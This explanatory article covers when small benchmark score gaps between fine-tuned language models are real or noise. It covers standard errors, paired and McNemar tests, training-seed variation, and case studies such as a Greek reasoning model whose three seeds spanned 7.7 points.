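# Small benchmark gaps between fine-tuned models: when they are real and when they are noise

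## What a score gap between two models is made of

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a narrower set of data or tasks. A medical software firm might train a general language model on clinical questions, or a research group might train one to reason in Greek. The original model is called the base model. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, so many small teams do it.

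To learn whether the extra training helped, developers run the models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the percentage that each model gets right. Papers and product announcements then rank fine-tuned models by gaps that are often only one to five percentage points wide. A percentage point is the unit of a plain difference between two percentages, so the step from 80% to 82% is two points. (Announcements sometimes restate such a step as a relative improvement, here 2.5%, or as 10% fewer errors.)

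Suppose two teams fine-tune the same base model in different ways and test the results on the same 200 questions. Model A gets 160 right (80%) and Model B gets 164 right (82%), so the second team announces a two-point improvement. Whether that four-question gap means anything depends on what else could have moved the scores: the questions that happened to be on the test, the answers the models happened to give, the training runs that produced the models, and the way the testers set up the test.

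### Four sources of variation

The 200 questions in a benchmark are only some of the many its makers could have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from this larger, unseen population, and the score as an estimate of the model's average over all of it. Another draw of 200 might contain a few more questions that suit A, or a few more that suit B. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the number right would have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 5 across different draws of 100 questions, so a lead of two is unremarkable.

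Someone who cares only about these exact questions can ignore the chance involved in which questions were selected. *New Report* (2026), on AI evaluation, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. It notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim such as "B is better at medicine" is about generalized accuracy.

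The answers vary too, because a language model usually picks each token (a word or a piece of a word) by a weighted random draw. The same model can therefore get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The evaluation seed is the number that fixes these draws. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) scored unchanged models under three evaluation seeds on a 30-question mathematics exam. One model scored 44.6%, 46.5% and 44.2%, even though each score was an average over 32 answers to every question.

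Training also adds randomness to a score. Fine-tuning often adds new weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model, with random starting values, and it shuffles the training data. The training seed determines both the starting values and the data order. Running the same recipe (the same data, method and settings) with a new training seed produces a different checkpoint, or set of trained weights, with a somewhat different score. People usually infer that recipe B is worse than recipe A if B scores lower. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) points out that this inference assumes recipe A would get the same score if it were run twice. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been making the same inference before they checked that assumption.

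The test set-up includes the wording of the prompt, the length limit on answers, the rule for extracting the final answer, and the software and hardware that run the model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored the same set of answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems using three rules for finding the final number. Taking the last number in the text gave a score of 90.4%, and accepting only a number after a set marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is", often picked up intermediate arithmetic instead and gave 54.6%.

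Most testers would notice a drop to 54.6%. The 2.5-point difference between the first two rules is easier to miss, but it is larger than the gap between A and B. Verma also tested one model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in three compatible formats, and the scores ranged from 75.2% to 77.2%.

Even the hardware and batch size can change a model's score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had each model always choose the most likely token and varied only the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. These settings change the order in which the GPUs add numbers, which affects rounding in low-precision arithmetic. A tiny rounding difference can flip one token early in a long chain of reasoning and change the rest of the answer. Across twelve configurations, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for the four models on a 500-problem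 mathematics benchmark, and 9 points for one reasoning model on a 30-question exam.

The set-up can create a score gap even when it is the same for both models. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer in a particular format, and a rule for extracting answers may suit that format or clash with it. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, one model scores 0.3% when the rule requires an exact match and 80.0% when only the beginning has to match. *AuditKIT* (2026) compared three models on 100 sentiment questions, and the last-placed model scored 58%, against 90% and 93% for the others. Extracting its labels from the surrounding text made it competitive. Without that change, a larger test would only have measured the misleading gap more precisely.

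### The standard error of one score

Statistics handles the luck of the questions and answers better than it handles a faulty set-up. The basic tool is the standard error: the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, given the size of the sample. For a test on which every answer is simply right or wrong, Miller gives the formula

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. The term p(1 − p) is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a single right-or-wrong result. For model A the formula gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. For model B it gives 2.7 points. Since n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

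A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. For A it runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. The 95% means that intervals computed this way cover the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, as the 200 in this example are. Many benchmarks violate this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or translations of one question into many languages. Miller's correction for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark and multiplied it by 1.9 on a multilingual mathematics benchmark. An error bar also covers only the sources of variation included in its calculation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, is unusual in stating explicitly that its confidence intervals cover the sampling of questions but not changes of prompt.

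### From two scores to one gap

Both scores contain luck, so the gap between them does too. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.8² + 2.7²), or about 3.9 points, which is larger than that of either score. The 95% interval on the gap would then be 2 ± 7.7 points, so B could be anywhere from 5.7 points worse than A to 9.7 points better.

The calculation treats A and B as if they had sat different exams, when in fact they sat the same one. Wang compares the two situations. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both sat the same paper, that explanation is gone, and the same ten points count for more. A paired comparison makes use of this by setting the models side by side question by question. It requires information that the two totals do not contain,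 namely how often the models disagreed. Suppose that B alone was right on 14 questions and A alone on 10:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| A wrong | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

On 176 questions the models agree, and those questions add nothing to the gap. Now give each question a difference d: +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is 4/200, the same two points as before. Its standard error is

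standard error of the gap = √( Var(d) / n ) = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

where Var(d) is the variance of the 200 differences, b is 14 and c is 10. The result is about 2.4 points, and the interval runs from about −2.8 to +6.8. The data are the same, and the interval is more than a third narrower.

Pairing helps because the two scores share much of their luck. A draw with many hard questions lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared drop. In Miller's formula, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, a measure of how far their results rise and fall together. The benefit grows with the correlation between the models' results on individual questions, which is about 0.6 in the example. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models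 on popular benchmarks. Kotawala (2026) calculated in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that, for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the paired method typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one to detect the same gap.

Right-or-wrong answers can also be compared with McNemar's exact test, which uses only the disagreements. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) sets out the steps. If the models are equally good, each of the 24 disagreements is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 14 or more heads in 24 tosses is 0.27. Doubling it, to allow for a lead in either direction, gives a p-value of 0.54. This means that two equally good models that disagreed on 24 questions would split them at least this unevenly more than half the time.

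By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With 24 disagreements, that requires a split of at least 18 to 6, which is a gap of six points. A lead of four questions can never pass the exact test at this level. Even a 4 to 0 split, where one model wins every disagreement, gives a p-value of 0.125.

Fagerland and colleagues consider the exact test too cautious and recommend the mid-p test, a variant that gives the probability of the observed split half weight. Here its p-value is 0.42, so the conclusion is the same. The exact test is still in use. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), for example, uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

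### Which part of the noise repeated answers remove

With one answer per question, the standard error already contains both the luck of the questions and the luck of the answers. Miller separates them. Each question has a long-run average score for a given model, the share of right answers over endless attempts, and each single attempt departs from that average at random. The variance of the whole score then splits into two parts:

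variance of the score = ( variance between questions + variance within questions / K ) / n

Here K is the number of answers the tester averages for each question. Raising K shrinks only the part within questions, so shrinking the part between questions requires a larger n, the number of questions.

Model A's score of 80% is consistent with two extremes. A might always get the same 160 questions right and the same 40 wrong, in which case all the variance lies between questions, and a hundred answers to each would leave the standard error at 2.8 points. Or A might have an 80% chance on every question, in which case all the variance lies within questions, and ten answers to each would cut the standard error to 0.9 points. You can't tell these cases apart from one pass through the test, because both can give 160 right out of 200. Real models fall somewhere between. For a test where the model's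 chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, Miller calculates that two answers per question remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number of answers removes more than two thirds.

Pairing cancels much of the variance between questions but not the variance from answer sampling, so it makes collecting several answers per question more worthwhile. Wang measured both sources of variance for many model pairs and found that answer sampling usually contributes more in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 questions, two typical models that each get about half the questions right need a gap of about 11 points for significance without pairing and about 8 with it. With pairing and many answers per question, 2 to 4 points are enough. Testers can therefore detect a small real gap on a small test if they collect enough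 answers.

Miller advises against always taking the most likely token to remove the randomness in sampling answers, unless the tester wants to study the model in that mode. This takes less compute than sampling each question repeatedly, but it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variance within questions into variance between them, which repeated sampling doesn't reduce. In one of his worked examples, the variance between questions triples.

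Some papers report the spread over several evaluation seeds as their only error bar, which leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video, reports a standard deviation of less than half a point across three runs of one model on every task measured. It states that this figure can't be used to judge whether two models differ, because all three runs used the same questions.

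### A better checkpoint or a better recipe

The calculations so far compare two particular sets of weights. This is the relevant comparison for a hospital choosing between checkpoints A and B, because it will install one of them, and how other models from the same recipe might have turned out doesn't affect the choice. Most research papers instead claim that one recipe is better than another. That claim is about what happens when someone runs the recipe again, perhaps on another base model or with fresh data, so it must account for the variation between training runs.

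Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguished between comparing trained classifiers and comparing the procedures that train them. In his first example, the maker of an instrument that sorts blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into every machine, so the maker wants the best classifier. In his second, the maker of an e-mail program that learns each user's idea of junk mail ships the learning procedure, which runs afresh for every customer, so the maker wants the best procedure. Dietterich warned that McNemar's test on a single training run does not measure the variation that comes from training, so anyone who uses it to compare learning procedures must believe that variation is small. He still recommended it for procedures that take too much computation to run more than once, because it produced fewer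 false positives than the alternatives. Many teams that fine-tune large models also lack the computing resources for repeated runs.

Suppose that retraining either recipe moves the resulting model's true accuracy with a standard deviation of two points. The standard error of the gap is still 2.4 points for the checkpoint claim. For the recipe claim, it rises to √(2.4² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.7 points, because it must include the variation between training runs for both models. The interval widens to roughly −5.3 to +9.3. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error would be 2.8 points, because each recipe has only one training run. The two-point figure is made up for illustration, and a team with a single run per recipe cannot estimate the real one.

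A highly significant gap can therefore show that one checkpoint is better than another without showing that its training recipe is better. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, significant differences appeared more often than chance in the questions and answers would explain, because some runs of the same recipe had turned out better than others.

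Testing for both kinds of luck takes two checks. One compares several seeds on the same questions, and the other redraws the questions at random while keeping the same trained checkpoints. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports both checks, and each supported a small advantage for one training method over a control, before any correction for the number of comparisons.

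Confusion between the two claims also affects people who download models. *ConvMemory v2* (2026), a tool that ranks passages from past conversations, has a headline score estimated from five training seeds. The team did not keep those checkpoints, and the one it published came from a later export of the same recipe. According to the documentation, users should expect a result consistent with the headline score but not identical to it.

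### What a non-significant gap leaves open

A p-value of 0.54 does not show that A and B are equally good. The paired interval, from −2.8 to +6.8 points, includes zero but also gains of five or six points, which are large enough to matter to a buyer. The best single estimate is still a two-point lead for B. With so few questions, the test had low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. With 2,000 questions and the same rates of disagreement, B alone would be right on 140 and A alone on 100. The gap would still be two points, but the interval would run from about 0.5 to 3.5 and the p-value would be about 0.01.

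Large benchmarks have the same limit when the models are close. Kotawala checked whether MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark of 12,032 questions, was large enough to reliably detect a gap of the displayed size between each neighbouring pair of its top ten models. It was too small for four of the nine pairs, though Kotawala adds that such a result "does not assert equality of the two models". It was large enough for the other five, but one or two of those no longer met the standard once the calculation allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

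A claim that two models perform alike needs its own evidence. The researcher has to choose in advance a margin too small to matter, such as one point in either direction, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the score gap fits inside it. If A and B still disagreed on 12% of questions, this would take about 4,600 questions, even if their scores were equal.

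## A Greek reasoning model retrained with three seeds

In their August 2026 project, Kirouane and Petrocheilos of Sophea AI, a company laboratory in Athens, set out to make existing models reason in Greek, not to study seeds. When asked a question in Greek, the base models wrote their reasoning trace (the working that comes before the answer) in English or a mixture of languages. None of 1,000 traces was in Greek, so a Greek speaker could not easily check the working.

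The team fine-tuned mixture-of-experts models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights, called experts. The models have 21 to 36 billion weights but use only 3.6 to 4.0 billion per token, which reduces the compute needed to run them. The team used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, called adapters.

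The training data had 118,092 rows. Half contained reasoning traces in Greek, and the other half were ordinary instructions and conversations without any. The team tested each model on 1,000 Greek questions and averaged the scores for mathematics, commonsense and logic. Alibaba's base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 77.2, and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5. For several weeks Kirouane and Petrocheilos blamed the data. They built five more corpora, tried selecting the best rows and changed the training schedule. They attributed the gaps between single runs to these changes.

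### The same recipe run three times

Then they took one configuration, the Alibaba model trained on the reasoning rows alone, and ran it with three training seeds.

| Training seed | Score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores span 7.7 points and have a standard deviation of 4.4. The runs differed only in the adapters' starting values and the order of the training data. The models answered by greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token), which involves no random sampling. Yuan and colleagues showed that greedy answers can still change with the hardware, but when the Greek team regenerated a released checkpoint's answers to all 5,156 questions of its full benchmark, every answer was identical. This leaves training as the source of the spread.

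Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare this spread with a sampling error of ±3.4 points, which is how much they estimate the score would change with a different draw of 1,000 questions. They judge training variation to be about twice as large. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs is two and a half times that.

Every accuracy gap they had been interpreting was smaller than 7.7 points, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They now list the choice of corpus among the questions they can't settle with their evidence.

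The team also tested whether data selection helped. An earlier model had trained on the 15,607 reasoning rows that scored highest for signs of real problem-solving, such as noticing a mistake and going back. The team recorded a prediction that these rows would beat randomly drawn ones by more than two points, then used the same recipe to train on 15,607 random rows. Training on the selected rows gave 69.5, on the random rows 69.0, and on all 62,562 available rows 69.5.

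The team heads this result "Data selection does nothing", but one run per condition can't show that. If runs vary by 4.4 points, a half-point gap is compatible with a real advantage of several points for either set. The control does remove the team's own evidence that selection helped.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

To compare two recipes fairly, a team can run each with n seeds and compare the averages. If single runs have a standard deviation σ, the gap between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Kirouane and Petrocheilos ask how large n must be to detect a true gap Δ with 90% power at the 5% significance level. The true gap must then be at least 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors wide. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance that the measured gap clears that bar. Solving for n gives

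n ≥ 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²

With σ = 4.4, detecting the team's largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, requires 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 / 6.3)² = 10.2 seeds per recipe, which rounds up to 11. Detecting an effect of 3.2 points requires 39.7, which rounds up to 40. Comparing two recipes would therefore take 22 or 80 training runs, and the team could afford neither. Accepting 80% power instead of 90% would replace 1.28 with 0.84 and lower the requirement to 8 or 30 seeds per recipe.

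These numbers depend heavily on σ, and three runs give only a loose estimate of it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a 95% confidence interval for σ from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take 3 seeds per recipe at the lower end of that interval and 406 at the upper end. The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when two runs land near 76 and the third at 68.7. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial on reinforcement learning experiments, that a test's stated error rates can be inaccurate when its assumptions don't hold.

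More runs would make the estimate of σ more precise. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot with about ten seeds, then calculating how many the full comparison needs. The interval for σ runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten seeds, compared with about 0.5 to 6.3 times with three.

A team that can't run one recipe ten times can pool the variation from several recipes, if they are all about equally noisy. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch, does this with six or seven groups of three runs. It treats a gap between two single runs as noise if the gap is smaller than two standard errors. One standard error of the gap is √2 × σ, where σ is the pooled standard deviation between runs of the same recipe.

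With σ = 4.4, this rule gives a standard error of 6.2 points and a threshold of 12.4 for the Greek model. With σ = 2.3, the threshold would be 6.5. The 7.7-point range that Kirouane and Petrocheilos judge gaps against falls between these thresholds, so it is only a rough test. A range also tends to grow with more runs, so it can't serve as a fixed threshold.

Three seeds can still provide some evidence about large effects. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (Kirouane, 2026), a follow-up from November, used three seeds for each main comparison between small Greek-English models trained from scratch. Two designs ranked in one order at seed 42 and the opposite order at the other two seeds. Adding experts had a much larger effect and helped at every seed. Kirouane calls three seeds "descriptive evidence from a small sample, not calibrated significance tests". The caution is reasonable, since two equally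 good designs would finish in the same order at all three seeds a quarter of the time.

### The collapsed run

Almost all of the spread comes from seed 43, since the other two scores differ by 0.2 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge this, describing the pattern as an occasional failure and estimating that roughly one run in three scores about eight points low. But one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

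The collapse matters even if it is much rarer than estimated. A team that happened to start with seed 43 would have recorded 68.7 as the recipe's score. If one run in three collapses, two single runs of the same recipe would differ by about 7.5 points 44% of the time. If one in ten collapses, this would still happen 18% of the time. Collapses are also easy to miss. If one run in five collapses, three seeds would all train normally about half the time.

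Nearly all of the 7.5-point drop in the three-subject average came from the logic questions. The logic score was 20.6 points lower with seed 43 than with seed 42, which lowers the average by 6.9 points. The average for mathematics and commonsense, calculated from the same figures, was about 86, 85 and 88 for the three seeds.

The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the logic score averages the share of correct answers in each class. In one model, changing the seed cut the share for "true" from 84.7% to 17.3% but didn't affect the other two classes. With the new seed, the model answered "unknown" to many questions it had answered "true" before. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the model's default guess, with no loss of ability. Because the score averages three classes, the change in "true" alone lowers it by about 22 points, close to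 the drop in the table.

The logic questions were also the weakest part of the test. The team found 175 of the original 450 shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Removing them changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

The missing final lines explain another part of the drop. The prompt requires the answer on a last line with fixed wording, and the collapsed model omitted that line on 41% of items. The scorer then searches the rest of the text for an answer, which is less reliable.

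A released model from the same project scored 83.3% in mathematics, but 95.8% when the team counted only answers that included the requested line, close to the base model's 96.0%. The released model's logic score rose only from 37.3% to 39.5% under the same count. If the collapsed model behaved similarly, missing lines account for a modest share of its drop, because most of that drop was in logic.

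Other fine-tuned models have collapsed in similar ways. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) also used adapters, training a model with 1.5 billion weights to choose the right software function for a request. With one training method, two seeds scored 86.5% and 83.8% on 111 test questions, and the third scored 0.9%. The failed checkpoint wrote out its reasoning but stopped before the line naming the function. With two other methods, the collapsed checkpoints named a function but confused related ones, such as those for returning and listing equipment.

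*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) documented the same kind of failure on a larger scale. The study fine-tuned BERT 625 times on each of three small datasets, combining 25 sets of starting weights with 25 data orders. On two of the datasets, the scores formed two separate clusters: runs that learned the task, and runs that did little better than always giving the most common answer. Starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the spread in scores. In the Greek study, one seed controlled both, so the collapse could have come from either. Models trained from scratch can fail too. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight runs of one recipe ended far behind the other five.

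Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest a cause specific to mixture-of-experts models, which is that different starting values may send tokens to different experts, so that different parts of the model learn. They did not train a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and they call doing so the cheapest experiment that would make their paper more precise.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether mixture-of-experts models vary more between seeds. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), using five seeds of each model type, found that they did when applied to new tasks, as judged by the error measure used in training. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), also with five seeds each, found no clear extra variation. Both trained models with well under 100 million weights from scratch, so neither result transfers easily to the Greek models.

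### Effects that survived

One accuracy effect held up with more runs. Six of the 15 fine-tuned Alibaba models had trained only on reasoning rows, and the other nine had gone through a second phase that added the ordinary conversations. The reasoning-only models averaged 73.6 and the two-phase models 66.7. This 6.9-point gap is close to the 6.3-point gap first seen between two single runs.

That gap is still less than 7.7 points, but an average over several runs varies less than a single run. With σ = 4.4, the standard error of the gap is 4.4 × √(1/6 + 1/9), or 2.3 points, so the gap is three standard errors. The collapsed run is one of the six reasoning-only models, so it lowers the winning recipe's average. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also ran a permutation test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps from every other way of dividing the 15 scores into groups of six and nine. It gave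 p = 0.0008, which corresponds to 4 of the 5,005 possible divisions.

The 15 models came from the project's history and differed in corpus as well as recipe. When the team shuffled scores only among models that shared a corpus version, 16 arrangements remained and p rose to 0.125. The lowest p-value this stricter test could have produced was 0.0625, so it could not have reached significance. The order reversed on OpenAI's model, where reasoning-only training scored 62.5 and two-phase training scored 68.1, although each score comes from a single run.

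The 6.9-point effect also partly reflects formatting. Two-phase models left out the requested final line on 33% to 40% of items, compared with 2% to 12% for the reasoning-only models outside the seed experiment. Some of the two-phase models probably reasoned just as well but didn't format the answer correctly.

Repeating runs doesn't protect against this kind of problem. In the same project, all 12 fine-tuned models in one comparison showed a commonsense deficit, averaging three points. When the team asked the same questions again but requested only the letter of the answer, the deficit became a 1.7-point lead.

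A smaller gain may be real even though the team does not claim it. In a final experiment, the team trained the released Alibaba-based checkpoint further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet set criteria. The checkpoint scored 73.7 on the full benchmark before this training. Three versions trained with different rewards scored 77.2, 77.2 and 77.0, and a control trained with random rewards scored 74.0.

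Kirouane and Petrocheilos had committed in advance to treating any accuracy change within 7.7 points as noise. But that figure comes from separate fine-tuning runs that each began from the base model, whereas these versions all started from one checkpoint and used the same seed, so the noise between them could be much smaller. The gain also has a plausible explanation, since missing final lines fell from 24.1% to between 2.5% and 5.6%. Still, each version was trained with only one seed, which is too few to tell whether the gain is real.

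Fine-tuning had its clearest effects on the reasoning traces. With all three seeds the traces were in Greek, and their typical length was 132, 148 and 152 words, compared with about 1,010 for the base model. That reduction of more than 850 words is over 40 times the 20-word spread between seeds. None of the accuracy effects was larger than the spread in accuracy between seeds, even though accuracy varied slightly less than length in relative terms.

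*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports a similar contrast for two other models. The share of valid traces at the end of fine-tuning differed by at most 6.6 points between two seeds, while on chemistry questions ordinary fine-tuning reduced one model's share to zero with both seeds. Other behaviour can vary far more between seeds. The Greek model's rate of missing final lines ranged from 3% to 41% across the same three seeds.

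## How large the seed effect is in other fine-tuned models

The 7.7-point range between seeds of the Greek model would be very unusual for some fine-tuned models and ordinary for others. Near the low end, *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) reports three runs at each of several adapter sizes, on a language task and an image task. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs at each size was only 0.05 to 0.14 points. Near the high end, *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports results for RoBERTa, an older language model from Meta, fine-tuned with ten seeds on each of several datasets. The standard deviation was 13.9 points on one dataset and 2.2 on another.

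The spread can differ as much between subjects for a single model. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can improve language models, includes results for a small Alibaba model trained with three seeds. Under the recipe that OpenAI's Codex agent devised, the standard deviation was 0.7 points on medical questions and 6.9 on programming. The spread also depends on the training method. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a 15-seed study of models that flag unsafe prompts, the standard deviation differed fivefold between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. A team therefore has to measure the spread for its own model, recipe and task instead of relying on a figure from another paper.

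### Leads of a few tenths of a point

Türker, Kızıloğlu and colleagues (2025) introduced TabiBERT, a Turkish encoder (a type of language model that developers fine-tune to classify, tag or search text). They compared it with other encoders on 27 datasets in eight categories, fine-tuning each model separately for each dataset. They used about 2,000 runs to choose the settings, then reported a single run per model and dataset in the main tables, always with seed 25.

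One category was language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. TabiBERT scored 84.51 on a 100-point scale and BERTurk, the previous best Turkish encoder, scored 84.33. The team later fine-tuned both models with five seeds. TabiBERT averaged 84.45 ± 0.13 and BERTurk 84.34 ± 0.14, where ± marks the standard deviation across seeds.

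The lead had shrunk from 0.18 to 0.11 points, with a standard error of √(0.13²/5 + 0.14²/5), or about 0.09. Welch's t-test, which divides a gap by its standard error, gave t = 1.23, below the roughly 2.3 needed for significance with five runs per model. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to +0.3, so TabiBERT may still have a tiny real lead. Detecting a true lead of 0.11 points would take 32 seeds per model, by the same formula that gave 11 seeds per recipe for the Greek model's largest effect.

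The team also reran four other categories with small gaps, but for three of them it reran only TabiBERT.

| Category | TabiBERT's lead in single runs | Lead after five seeds | Models rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | +0.18 | +0.11 | Both |
| Token classification | −0.25 | −0.06 | Both |
| Sentence similarity | −0.59 | −0.23 | TabiBERT only |
| Information retrieval | +0.60 | +0.77 | TabiBERT only |
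| Academic texts | +0.77 | +0.59 | TabiBERT only |

The direction held in all five. (The rival is BERTurk except on academic texts. The paper's appendix describes the 0.59-point lead there as a lead over BERTurk, but its own tables show that the comparison is with another encoder, YTU-Cosmos-BERT. The lead over BERTurk would be 0.88.)

Rerunning only one of two models reduces the noise in the gap between them less than rerunning both. If single runs of both models have a standard deviation σ, the gap between two single runs has a standard error of 1.41σ. Averaging five runs of one model against one run of the other lowers it to 1.10σ, while averaging five runs of each lowers it to 0.63σ. The model that isn't rerun may also be the one whose scores vary more. On token classification, which includes tagging names and parts of speech, BERTurk's standard deviation was 0.58 points and TabiBERT's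 was 0.08.

Türker and colleagues advise readers to treat margins below one point as "indicative rather than established". This weakens their claim that TabiBERT beats BERTurk in six of eight categories. One of the six is language inference, and another is text classification, where TabiBERT led by 0.02 points and the team ran no further seeds.

TabiBERT's two largest leads, 9.55 points on question answering and 2.41 on code search, are more likely to be real than its smaller ones. Neither category had repeated runs, but if code search were as noisy as the noisiest result the team measured, with a standard deviation of 0.58 for both models, the 2.41-point lead would still be almost three standard errors. All the reruns repeated only the fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much TabiBERT itself would change if the team trained it from scratch again.

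A lead of a few tenths of a point can also look real. *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning models with most of their weights compressed to four bits. On a model with 7 billion weights, the new method averaged 89.08 and the standard one 88.80 over three seeds each. The new method's worst run (88.97) beat the standard method's best (88.91). If the two methods were equally good, every run of one would still beat every run of the other one time in ten. The 0.28-point gap may therefore be real, but these runs aren't enough to be sure, and Islam treats the methods as equal in accuracy. On a smaller model, a lead of 0.14 points at one seed shrank to 0.09 over six seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.25.

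Islam also ran the new method three times with the same seed. Those runs had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, compared with 0.25 for six runs with different seeds. Runs with the same seed gave different results because the training software did not force the GPUs to repeat their arithmetic exactly. In this case, almost all of the apparent seed effect was variation that occurs even when the seed stays the same.

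The same experiment shows that three runs give little information about a method's stability. With three seeds per method, the variance of the new method's scores was 71 times that of the standard method's, a statistically significant difference. Adding a fourth seed for each method reduced the ratio to 1.9.

### New questions or new training runs

Many Nepali speakers type their language in Latin letters, with no standard spelling. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small base models (Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Google's Gemma-2-2B) on 9,000 instructions and answers. They converted most of this text to Latin script by a fixed rule. They trained each model with three seeds and tested it on 1,000 new examples.

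These tasks call for free text, so no answer is simply right or wrong. The main score, chrF++, measures how much a model's answer overlaps with a reference answer. It counts matching sequences of up to six characters and up to two words. It then combines the share of the answer that matches the reference with the share of the reference that the answer covers. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a good answer can score low if its wording differs from the reference.

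Fine-tuning raised the scores from between 10 and 14 to between 29.0 and 30.6, a gain far larger than any seed effect. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.62 points for Gemma, 0.76 for Llama and 0.97 for Qwen. Gemma trailed Qwen by 0.9 points with seed 42, 2.8 with seed 43 and 1.1 with seed 44. A team that compared Gemma's best run with Qwen's worst would have put Gemma ahead, 29.73 to 29.53.

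Pant and colleagues calculated two 95% intervals for each gap. The table includes a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, that they trained for a further comparison.

| Comparison | Gap in chrF++ | Question-level interval | Seed-level interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma minus Qwen | −1.59 | −2.01 to −1.14 | −3.58 to +0.40 |
| Gemma minus Llama 3B | −1.50 | −1.92 to −1.06 | −3.09 to +0.10 |
| Llama 8B minus Llama 3B | +0.68 | +0.26 to +1.10 | −0.98 to +2.33 |
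| Llama 3B minus Qwen | −0.09 | −0.50 to +0.31 | −2.12 to +1.93 |

For the question-level interval, the team kept the trained checkpoints and resampled the 1,000 test examples 2,000 times, with repeats allowed. For each sample, it recalculated both models' scores on the same examples and averaged them over seeds. The interval shows how much the gap might change if the team tested the same checkpoints on another set of examples of the same kind.

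For the seed-level interval, the team kept the test set fixed and treated each model's three scores as a sample of what retraining could produce. This interval shows how much the gap might change if someone ran the recipes again. The first interval suits a claim about these checkpoints. A claim about the recipes has to account for both kinds of variation, which neither interval does alone.

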